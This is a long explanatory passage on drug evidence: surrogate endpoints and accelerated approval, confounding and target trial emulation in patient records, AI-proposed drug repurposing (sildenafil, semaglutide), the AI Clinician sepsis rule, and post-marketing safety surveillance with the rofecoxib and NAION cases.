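The last row overlaps with the others. Its figure is lower than the first row's because the FDA converted some approvals based on another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grows. The 43% does not mean that the other 57% of uses were worthless, since some trials were unfinished and others did not measure survival well.

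Over the decade that Liu and colleagues studied, the typical time from accelerated to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. Withdrawal can still take much longer. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, because it reduced births before 37 weeks. In 2019 a trial in about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in late 2022 allows the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

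### When acting early is justified

Waiting also leads to preventable deaths. If a disease affects 10,000 people at any given time and kills 20% of them each year, a drug that cuts deaths by a fifth would save 400 lives a year. A three-year wait for a confirmatory trial would then mean 1,200 preventable deaths. IPF is close to this example, because about half of the patients diagnosed when rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began may have died by the time its results are published.

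The argument for early approval depends on the chance of hidden harm. If the drug has a 40% chance of cutting deaths by a fifth, a 20% chance of raising them by a fifth and otherwise does nothing, early approval saves 240 lives on average. If the chances of benefit and harm are reversed, it causes 240 additional deaths on average. A trial that measures only the surrogate provides little evidence about which case applies. Early approval can also delay the answer, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

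Early approval is easier to defend when the surrogate has a strong record of predicting clinical outcomes. The amount of HIV in the blood is a good surrogate because the virus causes the disease and several kinds of drugs that suppress it have prevented illness and death. LDL cholesterol has similar support from genetics and from trials of statins and PCSK9 antibodies.

Even a surrogate like this can fail with a new drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by about 25% and raised HDL ("good") cholesterol by about 72%. In a trial of 15,067 patients published in 2007, 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure and altered hormone levels, effects that cholesterol readings don't measure. The risk that a surrogate will fail is greatest for drugs with a new target and a new molecule, like rentosertib, because doctors have no experience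 of their other effects.

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping patients in their randomised groups after measuring the surrogate. In the nerandomilast trial, patients continued on the drug or placebo after week 52, so the investigators could keep comparing deaths and hospital admissions between the groups.

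## Patient records as a substitute for trials

For drugs already on the market, much of the time needed to observe patient outcomes has already passed. Hospitals and insurers hold years of records on who took which drug and how they fared, and an analyst can search them in weeks. These records cannot help with a new molecule like rentosertib, but they suit AI proposals for new uses of existing drugs and treatment rules that apply existing drugs in a new way.

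### What adjustment can repair

The main obstacle is confounding. The table shows how much of it an analyst can remove when doctors give a useless drug mainly to severe cases.

| Patients | Treated | Treated who died | Untreated | Untreated who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 170 (17%) | 1,000 | 80 (8%) |

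Stratifying, or comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild, correctly shows no difference, although the bottom row makes the drug look deadly.

If the records omit severity, the analyst has only the bottom row. Inaccurate records of severity are nearly as bad. Suppose severity is recorded wrongly for one patient in five. Among patients recorded as severe, 19.1% of the treated and 12.5% of the untreated die. Among those recorded as mild, the figures are 12.5% and 5.9%. Adjusting for recorded severity reduces the false difference only from 9 percentage points to 6.6.

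Real analyses involve dozens of characteristics, and stratifying by all of them would leave almost nobody in each group. Analysts therefore often estimate a propensity score, a patient's probability of receiving the drug given everything in the record, and match treated and untreated patients with similar scores. This balances the recorded characteristics, but it balances unrecorded ones only to the extent that they are correlated with recorded ones.

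### Target trial emulation

Other errors come from the study's design. In target trial emulation, the analyst first writes the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer the question, then copies each part as closely as the records allow. The table shows how this might work for a trial of whether sildenafil prevents dementia.

| Part of the protocol | Target trial | Copy in the records |
|---|---|---|
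| Who may enrol | People over 65 with high pressure in the lung arteries and no dementia | People whose insurance claims show the same history |
| Treatments | Start sildenafil or start another drug for the same condition | First prescription of either, after a year without both |
| Assignment | By chance | Matching on recorded characteristics |
| Start of follow-up | Day of random assignment | Day of the first prescription |
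| Outcome | Dementia diagnosed by the trial's doctors | A dementia code in the claims |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as assigned | Compare people by the drug they started |

Patient records can make a useless drug look effective if the analyst starts follow-up before treatment begins. Suppose 1,000 people leave hospital after a heart attack and 100 die in the first six months. Doctors then start half of the 900 survivors on a useless drug, and 10% of each half die over the next six months. An analyst who counts deaths from the day of discharge finds that 45 of the 450 users died (10%), compared with 145 of the 550 non-users (26%). The drug seems to have cut deaths by more than half, but only because patients had to survive six months to become users. Epidemiologists call those six months immortal time. The error disappears if the analyst starts follow-up for both groups at six months.

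A second error comes from including prevalent users, people who were already taking the drug when the study began. If a drug kills 5% of those who start it, all within three months, a study of established users will miss those deaths. This mistake helped to make hormone therapy after the menopause look good for the heart. Emulations avoid it by including only new users.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of observational studies and the loss of susceptible patients before follow-up in 44%. They also describe a Swedish study of when to start dialysis, in which the target trial emulation agreed with the randomised trial, but conventional analyses that introduced timing errors reversed the association.

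### How often emulations match real trials

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded largely by the FDA, is the best-known test of the method. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempts to copy 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. The team chose trials that claims data could plausibly reproduce and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments. It matched new users of each drug on more than 100 characteristics.

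Results from the claims and the trials had a correlation of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91). The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the team could copy closely and 0.53 (interval 0 to 0.83) for the other 16. But the team defined a close copy only after running the emulations, and removing one or two outlying trials moved the overall correlation to between 0.44 and 0.86.

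The table gives hazard ratios for six of the trials. A value below 1 favours the drug named first.

| Comparison | Close copy? | Trial | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liraglutide and placebo, diabetes | Yes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Empagliflozin and placebo, diabetes | Yes | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Telmisartan and ramipril, high heart risk | Yes | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
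| Saxagliptin and placebo, diabetes | No | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Zoledronic acid and placebo, osteoporosis | No | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Sacubitril-valsartan and enalapril, heart failure | No | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

Adjustment usually moved the estimate towards the trial's result, but for saxagliptin it removed only about half the error. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary care, so the team compared saxagliptin with a much cheaper, older class of drugs that it did not expect to affect the outcome. People who get expensive new drugs tend to be richer, and claims data record wealth poorly. The confidence interval from the claims data was narrow, 0.76 to 0.86, and did not include the trial's result.

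The individual results are less reassuring than the correlation about whether a drug works at all. In 14 of the 30 pairs with a pooled result, the trial found no statistically significant difference, but in eight of those 14 the claims data showed a significant benefit for the drug under test. Some of these benefits may be real, because the claims data covered more patients and could detect smaller effects. Even so, if records show a benefit for 80% of drugs that work and 30% of those that do not, a favourable result multiplies the odds that a drug works by 2.7. That is roughly as much as genetic support does and far less than the factor of 16 for the positive randomised study described earlier.

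Records can disagree with trials without being wrong. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) found that three features of a trial accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance: starting treatment in hospital, where claims do not record drugs; making patients stop their usual medicines on entry; and testing a drug whose effect is delayed. Delay matters because patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug before it has had time to work. The analysis covered only 29 pairs and searched 1,024 combinations of features, so its findings may fit these trials better than others. If the finding about delay is right, records are least reliable for slow diseases, where developers most want an alternative to trials.

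Newer work shows weaker agreement across a wider range of studies. Wang, Tang and colleagues pooled 106 pairs of trials and emulations and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results, rising to 0.83 for the 62 emulations that closely copied their trials. On average the emulations were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, but 18 of the 106 differed substantially from their trials. All the emulations came after the trials were published, so analysts could have known which result to aim for. An AI proposal usually has no finished trial to copy. The review cites an earlier study of 16 questions in which analyses of routine records appeared before the trials and markedly overestimated survival benefits.

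Forecasts of unfinished trials are a fairer test. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026) present seven in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, and six of those trials now have results. Four forecasts differed from the trial result by no more than chance could explain. The most impressive was for semaglutide tablets and heart disease, where insurance claims gave a hazard ratio of 0.85 and the trial gave 0.86. Another of the four was easy to match because the trial stopped early and its confidence interval was wide (0.59 to 2.79). The other two forecasts missed. One showed no difference between diabetes treatments, although the trial did, and the other underestimated how much less bleeding one blood thinner causes than another.

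Wang and Schneeweiss propose a procedure for studying new uses of existing drugs. An analyst first emulates, in patient records, a completed trial of the drug in its established use. If the results agree well enough, the analyst uses the same data and methods to study the new use, then adjusts the estimate and its uncertainty for the disagreement with the trial. This assumes that the bias is similar in both uses, which nobody can test without a trial of the new use. The assumption is plausible when a drug used in hip surgery is considered for knee surgery, but much less plausible when a heart drug is considered for dementia.

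### Sildenafil and Alzheimer's disease

Li and Gozes (2026), in *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease*, cite a count of 573 existing drugs proposed for the disease in 124 studies. They found no existing drug chosen by computer that had shown efficacy in a Phase 3 Alzheimer's trial by July 2026.

Sildenafil, sold as Viagra, is one of the best-known candidates. Feixiong Cheng's team at the Cleveland Clinic used a map of how human proteins interact, in which the genes linked to a disease tend to cluster. A model scored drugs by how close their targets were to the clusters associated with Alzheimer's, and sildenafil ranked near the top. The team then analysed insurance claims from 7.23 million Americans. Cleveland Clinic (2021) announced that people who took sildenafil were 69% less likely to develop the disease. Physician's Weekly gives the hazard ratio as 0.31 (95% confidence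 interval 0.25 to 0.39) over six years, compared with matched people who did not take it.

The confidence interval is narrow because the database is huge, but the comparison is poor. Most people who take sildenafil are men seeking treatment for erectile dysfunction, so they are likely to be sexually active and well enough to see a doctor about it. Someone in the early, undiagnosed stages of dementia is less likely to ask for the drug. *Are phosphodiesterase Type 5 inhibitors potential therapies for Alzheimer's disease?* (Newby, 2022) points out that the disease process begins decades before symptoms. It may therefore have influenced who took the drug.

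Cheng's team also compared sildenafil with four other drugs, and *PDE5 inhibitor drugs for use in dementia* reports that the lower risk appeared in every comparison. But the four drugs treat diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease, all of which can raise the risk of dementia. A good comparison drug has to treat the same condition in similar patients.

Desai and colleagues (2022), the subject of Newby's commentary, used such a drug. They studied patients with pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which doctors treat with sildenafil or endothelin receptor antagonists. People who started sildenafil or a close relative developed dementia at almost the same rate as those who started the alternative, with a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43). That interval rules out a 69% reduction but not a 25% one.

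The result would also be misleading if the comparison drugs protected the brain too. *A case-control study of phosphodiesterase-5 inhibitor use and Alzheimer's disease* (Henry and Pellegrino, 2023) found some support for this. Among patients with pulmonary hypertension, those with dementia had 54% lower odds of having taken a drug in sildenafil's class, and 63% lower odds of having taken an endothelin receptor antagonist. It is more likely that doctors prescribe specialist treatments less often to patients in cognitive decline than that two unrelated classes of drug both prevent dementia.

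Other studies fall in between. *Phosphodiesterase Type 5 Inhibitors in Men With Erectile Dysfunction* compared British men who started these drugs with men who did not, and found an 18% lower risk of Alzheimer's disease in those who started them. A meta-analysis, *Sildenafil and risk of Alzheimer disease*, gives a pooled hazard ratio of 0.47, but about 98% of the variation among its studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average means little. Sildenafil may have a small benefit, but detecting it would take a randomised trial.

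### Semaglutide and the EVOKE trials

Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, has had that trial. A trial emulation using 116 million health records had found that people with diabetes who started semaglutide were 40% to 70% less likely to receive an Alzheimer's diagnosis over three years than those who started other diabetes drugs. The difference was largest in the comparison with insulin, which doctors often reserve for advanced diabetes. Li and Gozes note that a study of British records produced a conflicting result. They also report that AI systems that summarised the literature favoured the drug, but warn against treating such summaries as separate evidence because the summaries draw on the same published studies.

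In November 2025 two Phase 3 trials, EVOKE and EVOKE+, missed their main goal because semaglutide tablets did not slow decline in people with early Alzheimer's disease, as measured on a standard scale of memory, judgement and daily functioning. The trials had randomly assigned 3,808 people to the drug or a placebo for 104 weeks. Gesund.at's *Semaglutid zeigt keine Wirkung bei Alzheimer* (2025) reports that some biological markers of the disease improved anyway, which makes this another case of a surrogate improving without the clinical outcome.

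The patient records and the trials addressed different questions. The records covered people with diabetes and no dementia, while the trials enrolled people who already had symptoms and whose brains contained amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Stina Börchers, a neuroscientist quoted in *Popular GLP-1 weight loss drugs linked to potential effects on brain health* (Gray, 2026), says any benefit may depend on treating people before significant damage occurs. She considers people with obesity or diabetes the most likely to benefit.

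Some randomised evidence suggests that semaglutide and the related drug liraglutide lower the risk of dementia. Nørgaard and colleagues (2022) pooled three heart trials of these drugs in people with diabetes and found 15 cases of dementia among those taking the drugs and 32 among those taking placebo. Random assignment rules out confounding, but 47 cases are few, and the trials were not designed to study dementia.

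The records showed a large difference within three years, which weakens timing as an explanation. If semaglutide worked only by preventing the earliest damage, the benefit should take many years to appear, because people diagnosed within three years must already have had the disease in their brains at the start. A drug could produce an early difference by protecting blood vessels and so delaying symptoms, but doctors' reluctance to start a new drug in patients with failing memory would produce the same pattern.

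Hölscher (2026), in *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties*, offers another explanation for the failed trials: very little semaglutide enters the brain. Hölscher argues that liraglutide is more promising because it improved cognitive test results in a Phase 2 trial. Li and Gozes point out that liraglutide missed that trial's main goal, a measure of the brain's use of sugar. Even if Hölscher is right, poor entry into the brain cannot explain why the patient records looked so good, because it would make a direct effect on the brain less likely in those patients too.

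The EVOKE trials show that semaglutide does not treat established Alzheimer's disease at the dose tested. They leave open whether it prevents dementia in people with diabetes, although the benefit is probably smaller than patient records suggest. Patient records accurately forecast semaglutide's effect on heart disease, but they may be less reliable for dementia, which can alter what doctors prescribe long before anyone diagnoses it. A heart attack has a clear date and rarely affects prescriptions years in advance.

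### The AI Clinician

Treatment rules are harder to judge from records than single drugs because a rule involves a series of decisions. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues (2018) developed for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the software sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 dose combinations in each, aiming to reduce deaths. It learned from records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions and treated no patients during training.

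Its developers estimated that patients would do better under the rule than under their doctors. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one way of treating patients from records of another. A common version, importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (probability that the rule chooses the dose given ÷ probability that doctors choose it).

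If the rule recommends exactly one dose at each step, a patient's record gets zero weight when the doctor departs from the rule even once. Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each of ten steps. Only about one record in 1,024 then matches throughout, and it counts for 1,024 patients. Of 17,000 records, about 17 would remain, so one extra death among them could change the conclusion. With 90% agreement at each step, about 35% of the records would be usable. The method therefore works best for rules that closely resemble what doctors already do, and those rules have the least room to improve on current practice.

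To calculate the weights, the analyst must also know how likely doctors were to choose each dose, given everything the doctors knew. If a doctor gave more fluid because a patient looked grey and confused, and nobody recorded those signs, the weights will be wrong and the results will again be confounded.

Critics have shown that such an evaluation can favour a dangerous rule. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a rule that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat them, so these patients' records don't match the rule and receive almost no weight. Most of the deaths therefore drop out of the calculation, and the rule gets an excellent score. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises another criticism, that the learned rule can favour rare treatments on very little evidence. Very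 ill patients often die on the usual treatment, so its estimated value is reliably low. A rare treatment can look much better because three patients who received it happened to survive. With 18,750 combinations of state and dose to choose from, some will look good by chance, which is the winner's curse again.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply by the AI Clinician's developers, argues that there was no sign of the rule favouring the least sick patients, and that where doctor and rule disagree, the records provide little evidence about which was right. It also acknowledges that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the developers' estimate might be biased. The reply is fair, but the rule could help or harm patients only where it disagrees with their doctors.

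Sepsis patients usually recover or die within weeks, so a randomised trial of a rule can show its effect quickly, but enrolling enough patients can be difficult. A trial would need about 900 per group to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 15%, and about 100,000 per group to detect a fall to 19.5%. Developers who believe their rule has a large benefit can therefore test it at reasonable cost.

### Should medical AI learn from outcomes?

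Most medical AI learns about treatment from text. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue that developers should instead train it on what happened to real patients and test it against randomised trials. The large language models they surveyed learn from publications, guidelines and exam questions, whereas doctors learn partly by seeing the consequences of treatment. Of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, only 16 were reusable tests of treatment decisions based on real outcomes.

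Kaul and Khurshid make a strong case against using guidelines as an answer key. Guidelines are slow to change, cover typical patients and set a defensible standard of care, which may not be the best treatment. They give the example of a woman with repeated inflammation of the pancreas who recovered on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They wrote an exam question about her and ran it through a published checking procedure based on the drug's official label. The procedure accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer, because labels do not cover unapproved uses. One recovery is weak evidence, but their preferred answer, "effective, with low certainty", allows for that.

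Agreement with doctors is not a safe substitute either. In one widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about the accuracy of medical answers as often as the doctors agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid show that the model's true accuracy on 5,105 of these judgements could have been 66% or 100%, because the benchmark contains only opinions to check them against.

The main objection is that a model trained on patient records learns their confounding. Trained on the 2,000 patients in the opening example, it would learn that the useless drug is associated with twice the death rate. Testing it on other patients from the same hospitals would seem to confirm this, because doctors there prescribe in the same way. Text has an advantage here, since good guidelines rest partly on randomised trials. A model trained only on the insurance claims in RCT-DUPLICATE might predict that sacubitril-valsartan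 is no better than enalapril for heart failure, whereas a model trained on the trial report would learn that sacubitril-valsartan reduced deaths and hospital admissions.

Kaul and Khurshid answer objections about privacy, messy data and the flaws of trials, but they do not discuss confounding in the training data. Testing models against randomised trials, as they propose, would expose much of it, and a model trained only on patient records could not have memorised the published results, as Fezzi's language models may have done. Where no trial exists, however, they suggest using held-out patient records to produce the reference answers. Those records may share the bias of the training data, in which case a model that repeated the bias would be scored as correct.

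## Safety surveillance after approval

Regulators also search patient records for side effects that the approval trials missed. Most trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to researchers cited by MDedge, a medical news outlet.

### What a trial without side effects can rule out

If none of the n patients who take a drug has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each patient has a risk p, the chance that none has the side effect is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if there are no cases among 3,000 patients, the risk could still be about 1 in 1,000, and the drug could harm about 1,000 people if a million took it.

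The rule is most useful for harms that almost never occur without the drug. Heart attacks and cancers are common enough without it that investigators have to compare rates between groups, which takes far more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group. For a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000, it needs about 235,000 in each.

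Companies rarely run trials of that size before approval, so many warnings come later. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Fricker, writing for the cancer news service ecancer, reports that these drugs had 123 later safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and 59 safety announcements. Within ten years of approval, 30.8% of the drugs had at least one such event, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years.

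Counts like this depend heavily on what qualifies as a safety event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But most of those actions were additions to the label's ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count.

### Reports from doctors and patients

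The oldest method of surveillance relies on spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients or companies describe a side effect they suspect. The World Health Organization collects these reports from more than 100 countries in a database called VigiBase. The reports don't show how many people took each drug, so analysts can't use them to calculate a risk. Instead, analysts measure disproportionality, which is whether an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

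| | Reports of sudden vision loss | All other reports | Share with vision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 9,980 | 0.20% |
| All other drugs | 500 | 999,500 | 0.05% |

The reporting odds ratio is (20 ÷ 9,980) ÷ (500 ÷ 999,500), or about 4. This does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk, because the ratio can change while the drug's risk stays the same. If a news story prompted doctors to report another 60 old cases, the ratio would rise to 16. If 10,000 more patients on the drug reported nausea, it would fall from 4 to 2.

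With thousands of drugs and thousands of possible side effects, some pairs will have high ratios by chance. Analysts therefore shrink ratios based on few reports towards 1, much as a developer would correct for the winner's curse.

Missing reports are harder to correct for. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. Underreporting is a particular problem when the reaction is also a common illness, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

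### Sentinel and repeated testing

Active surveillance looks for harms in existing health data, so it does not depend on anyone suspecting the drug. The FDA's Sentinel system, created in 2008, is a network of insurance claims and health records. It covered 178 million people by 2016, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018). Analysts can count how many people started a drug and how many of them later had a particular diagnosis, then compare that rate with the rate among people who started another drug. Spontaneous reports can't provide these rates because they don't include the number of people who took the drug. But the comparison is not randomized, so it can be confounded, and doctors may have recorded the diagnosis wrongly.

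Analysts want to check such data repeatedly so that they can act as soon as a harm becomes visible, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If an analyst tests a harmless drug ten times as data accumulate, each time at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A sequential test sets a stricter threshold for each check. With ten evenly spaced checks, a threshold of about 1.1% keeps the overall chance at 5%, though real harms then take somewhat longer to detect. The stricter threshold corrects only for chance differences between the groups. If people who take the drug are slightly sicker than the comparison group, the test will raise an alarm once there are enough data, even if the drug is harmless.

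### Rofecoxib

Merck developed rofecoxib (Vioxx), an arthritis painkiller, to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs, and the FDA approved it in 1999. In *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, Karha and Topol (2004) write that the FDA based its approval on trials lasting three to six months in patients at low risk of heart disease. Topol was an early critic of the drug.

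The first strong warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients. The trial could not test this because it had no placebo group, but naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks, prevents far fewer.

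| Date | Evidence | Reason for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | VIGOR: five times as many heart attacks as on naproxen | No placebo group |
| June 2001 | Merck's placebo-controlled trials combined: 35% more deaths and cardiovascular events | Borderline significance, and some trials unpublished |
| 2002 | Tennessee insurance records: about twice the risk at high doses | Treatment not randomised |
| September 2004 | APPROVe: heart attack or stroke in 3.5% of patients, against 1.9% on placebo | Merck withdrew the drug |
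| Late 2004 | VigiBase: score for heart attacks passes the usual threshold | Drug already withdrawn |

The combined result for 2001 comes from an analysis that Ross and colleagues did years later. MDedge reports that all of them had consulted for people suing Merck, and that six of the trials, with 36% of the patients, became known only through the litigation. According to HCPLive, Merck's chief executive told the US Senate in November 2004 that until APPROVe, the company's combined trials had shown no difference from placebo in confirmed heart events. Ross and colleagues counted every death and cardiovascular event that investigators reported, whether or not a committee later confirmed it, so the two results measure different outcomes.

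Studies of patient records also gave inconsistent results. Karha and Topol list five, one of which found no increase in heart attacks with rofecoxib. The FDA changed the drug's label in 2002, but David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate that this had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). The trial that ended the dispute was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, and the excess of heart attacks and strokes became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. By then more than 80 million people had used the drug.

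Spontaneous reports gave almost no early warning of heart attacks on rofecoxib. Patadia and colleagues found that VigiBase received its first such report in late 2003. Of the 2,422 reports it eventually received, 93% were made after the drug's withdrawal about heart attacks that had happened before it. The score peaked in 2006 and 2008, when nobody was taking the drug.

Health records might have revealed the problem with rofecoxib sooner. In records from four European countries, Patadia and colleagues found a strong association by the third quarter of 2000, but their method did not adjust for confounding. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found an association using British records from the drug's first two years on the market. They compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with that patient's earlier use. This removes confounding by fixed traits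 such as sex, but it can exaggerate a new drug's risk because its growing popularity makes patients more likely to be taking it later. A more conventional comparison between patients needed three years of records to find the association.

Both teams also knew which drug and which harm to look for. If a surveillance system tests thousands of pairs of drugs and side effects, and the drug causes the side effect in only one pair in 100, most of the system's alarms will be false. A regulator in 2000 would have needed some way to tell rofecoxib from the false alarms. The VIGOR trial provided one, because a randomised trial and patient records that show the same harm are much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

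### Semaglutide and sudden loss of vision

NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy) is a loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that causes sudden, painless and often permanent loss of vision in one eye. It affects roughly 2 to 10 people per 100,000 over the age of 50 each year. In July 2024, more than six years after semaglutide's first approval, researchers at one American eye clinic reported that NAION was much more common in patients taking the drug.

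The clinic's patients were far from typical because other doctors had referred them with eye problems. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* notes that 8.9% of the clinic's semaglutide patients with diabetes developed NAION, whereas the rate in the paper's own 14 databases was at most 14.5 per 100,000 a year.

Larger studies gave smaller estimates. The table's figures for the clinic, the combined trials and Sentinel come from Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). The Danish figure comes from *Once-weekly semaglutide doubles the five-year risk of nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*, the figure for matched patients from *The Effect of Semaglutide and GLP-1 RAs*, and the score for spontaneous reports from *Divergent ocular safety profiles of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* (Li,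 Peng and Lei, 2026). Semaglutide is a GLP-1 drug, while DPP-4 and SGLT-2 inhibitors are other diabetes drugs.

| Evidence | Comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | Semaglutide and other drugs | 94 (reporting odds ratio) |
| One eye clinic, patients with diabetes | Semaglutide and other diabetes drugs | 4.28 (1.62–11.29) |
| 424,152 Danes with diabetes | Semaglutide and no semaglutide | 2.19 (1.54–3.12) |
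| 126 randomised trials combined | GLP-1 drugs and placebo or other drugs | About 1.7 (roughly 0.6–4.9) |
| Sentinel | GLP-1 drugs and DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.43 (1.02–2.01) |
| Sentinel | GLP-1 drugs and SGLT-2 inhibitors | 1.19 (0.91–1.54) |
| Matched patients, after five years | Semaglutide and no GLP-1 drug | 0.70 (0.52–0.94) |

The trials included 134,253 patients but only 15 probable cases of NAION, ten of them in patients taking GLP-1 drugs. Even after combining every trial, the FDA could not tell a harmless drug from one that quadruples the risk. The Sentinel result depends on which comparison drug is used, perhaps because doctors prescribe the two comparison drugs to different kinds of patients. It also averages over all GLP-1 drugs, which could hide a harm specific to semaglutide. Li and colleagues report a much weaker signal for liraglutide in spontaneous reports and none for dulaglutide,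 another GLP-1 drug.

Danish data suggest that many cases go unreported. By the end of May 2025, the Danish Medicines Agency had received 13 reports of NAION in people taking Ozempic, according to its *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*. The Danish cohort study, which ended in 2024, found 67 cases among people with diabetes who had used once-weekly semaglutide. The UK has more than ten times Denmark's population, but its regulator had received only three reports suggestive of NAION for all forms of semaglutide by August 2025, according to Pharmacy Business.

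In June 2025 the European regulator, EMA, concluded that the eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect of semaglutide. Its *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) estimates that the drug roughly doubles the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, adding about one case for every 10,000 people treated for a year. In November 2026 the FDA required a warning on all GLP-1 drugs, but described the risk as "potential". Nobody has established how the drugs would cause NAION. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) suggests that a rapid fall in blood sugar may contribute. But Li and colleagues note that most of this fall happens within four months, whereas the extra cases in a Danish and Norwegian study began to appear after about nine.

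Another suspected harm of the same drugs turned out to be a false alarm. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. FDA (2026) describes a combined analysis of 91 placebo-controlled trials and a Sentinel study of 2.2 million people, neither of which found an increased risk. In January 2026 the agency asked companies to remove the warning about this risk from the labels of three weight-loss drugs, which had carried it from the start because of experience with older weight-loss medicines.

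### What regulators will ask about zasocitinib

No AI-discovered drug has been fully approved, so there are no surveillance data on such drugs in ordinary American practice. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027 and the drug follows the pattern that Downing and colleagues found, it has roughly a one in three chance of a major safety event within ten years, and the first such event would typically come in 2031.

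Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum, but some took a placebo or another drug. If 2,000 took zasocitinib, a side effect that none of them had could still affect one patient in 670.

Regulators already know which harms to look for, because TYK2 belongs to a family of enzymes called Janus kinases, or JAKs. In 2012 the FDA approved tofacitinib, which blocks other members of the family, for rheumatoid arthritis on condition that its maker, Pfizer, ran a large safety trial. For that trial, Ytterberg and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 4,362 patients aged 50 or over, all with at least one additional risk factor for heart disease, to tofacitinib or a TNF blocker, an older type of arthritis drug, and followed them for a median of four years.

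| Outcome | Tofacitinib | TNF blocker | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, excluding common skin cancers | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.48 (1.04–2.09) |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.33 (0.91–1.94) |

The trial was designed to rule out an 80% increase in either risk, but it could not. In 2021, nine years after approval, the FDA strengthened the boxed warning on tofacitinib and extended it to two related drugs that had not been through such a trial. Like VIGOR, the trial had no placebo group, so it cannot show whether the older drug protected patients. This matters less here because patients with rheumatoid arthritis usually need one drug or the other.

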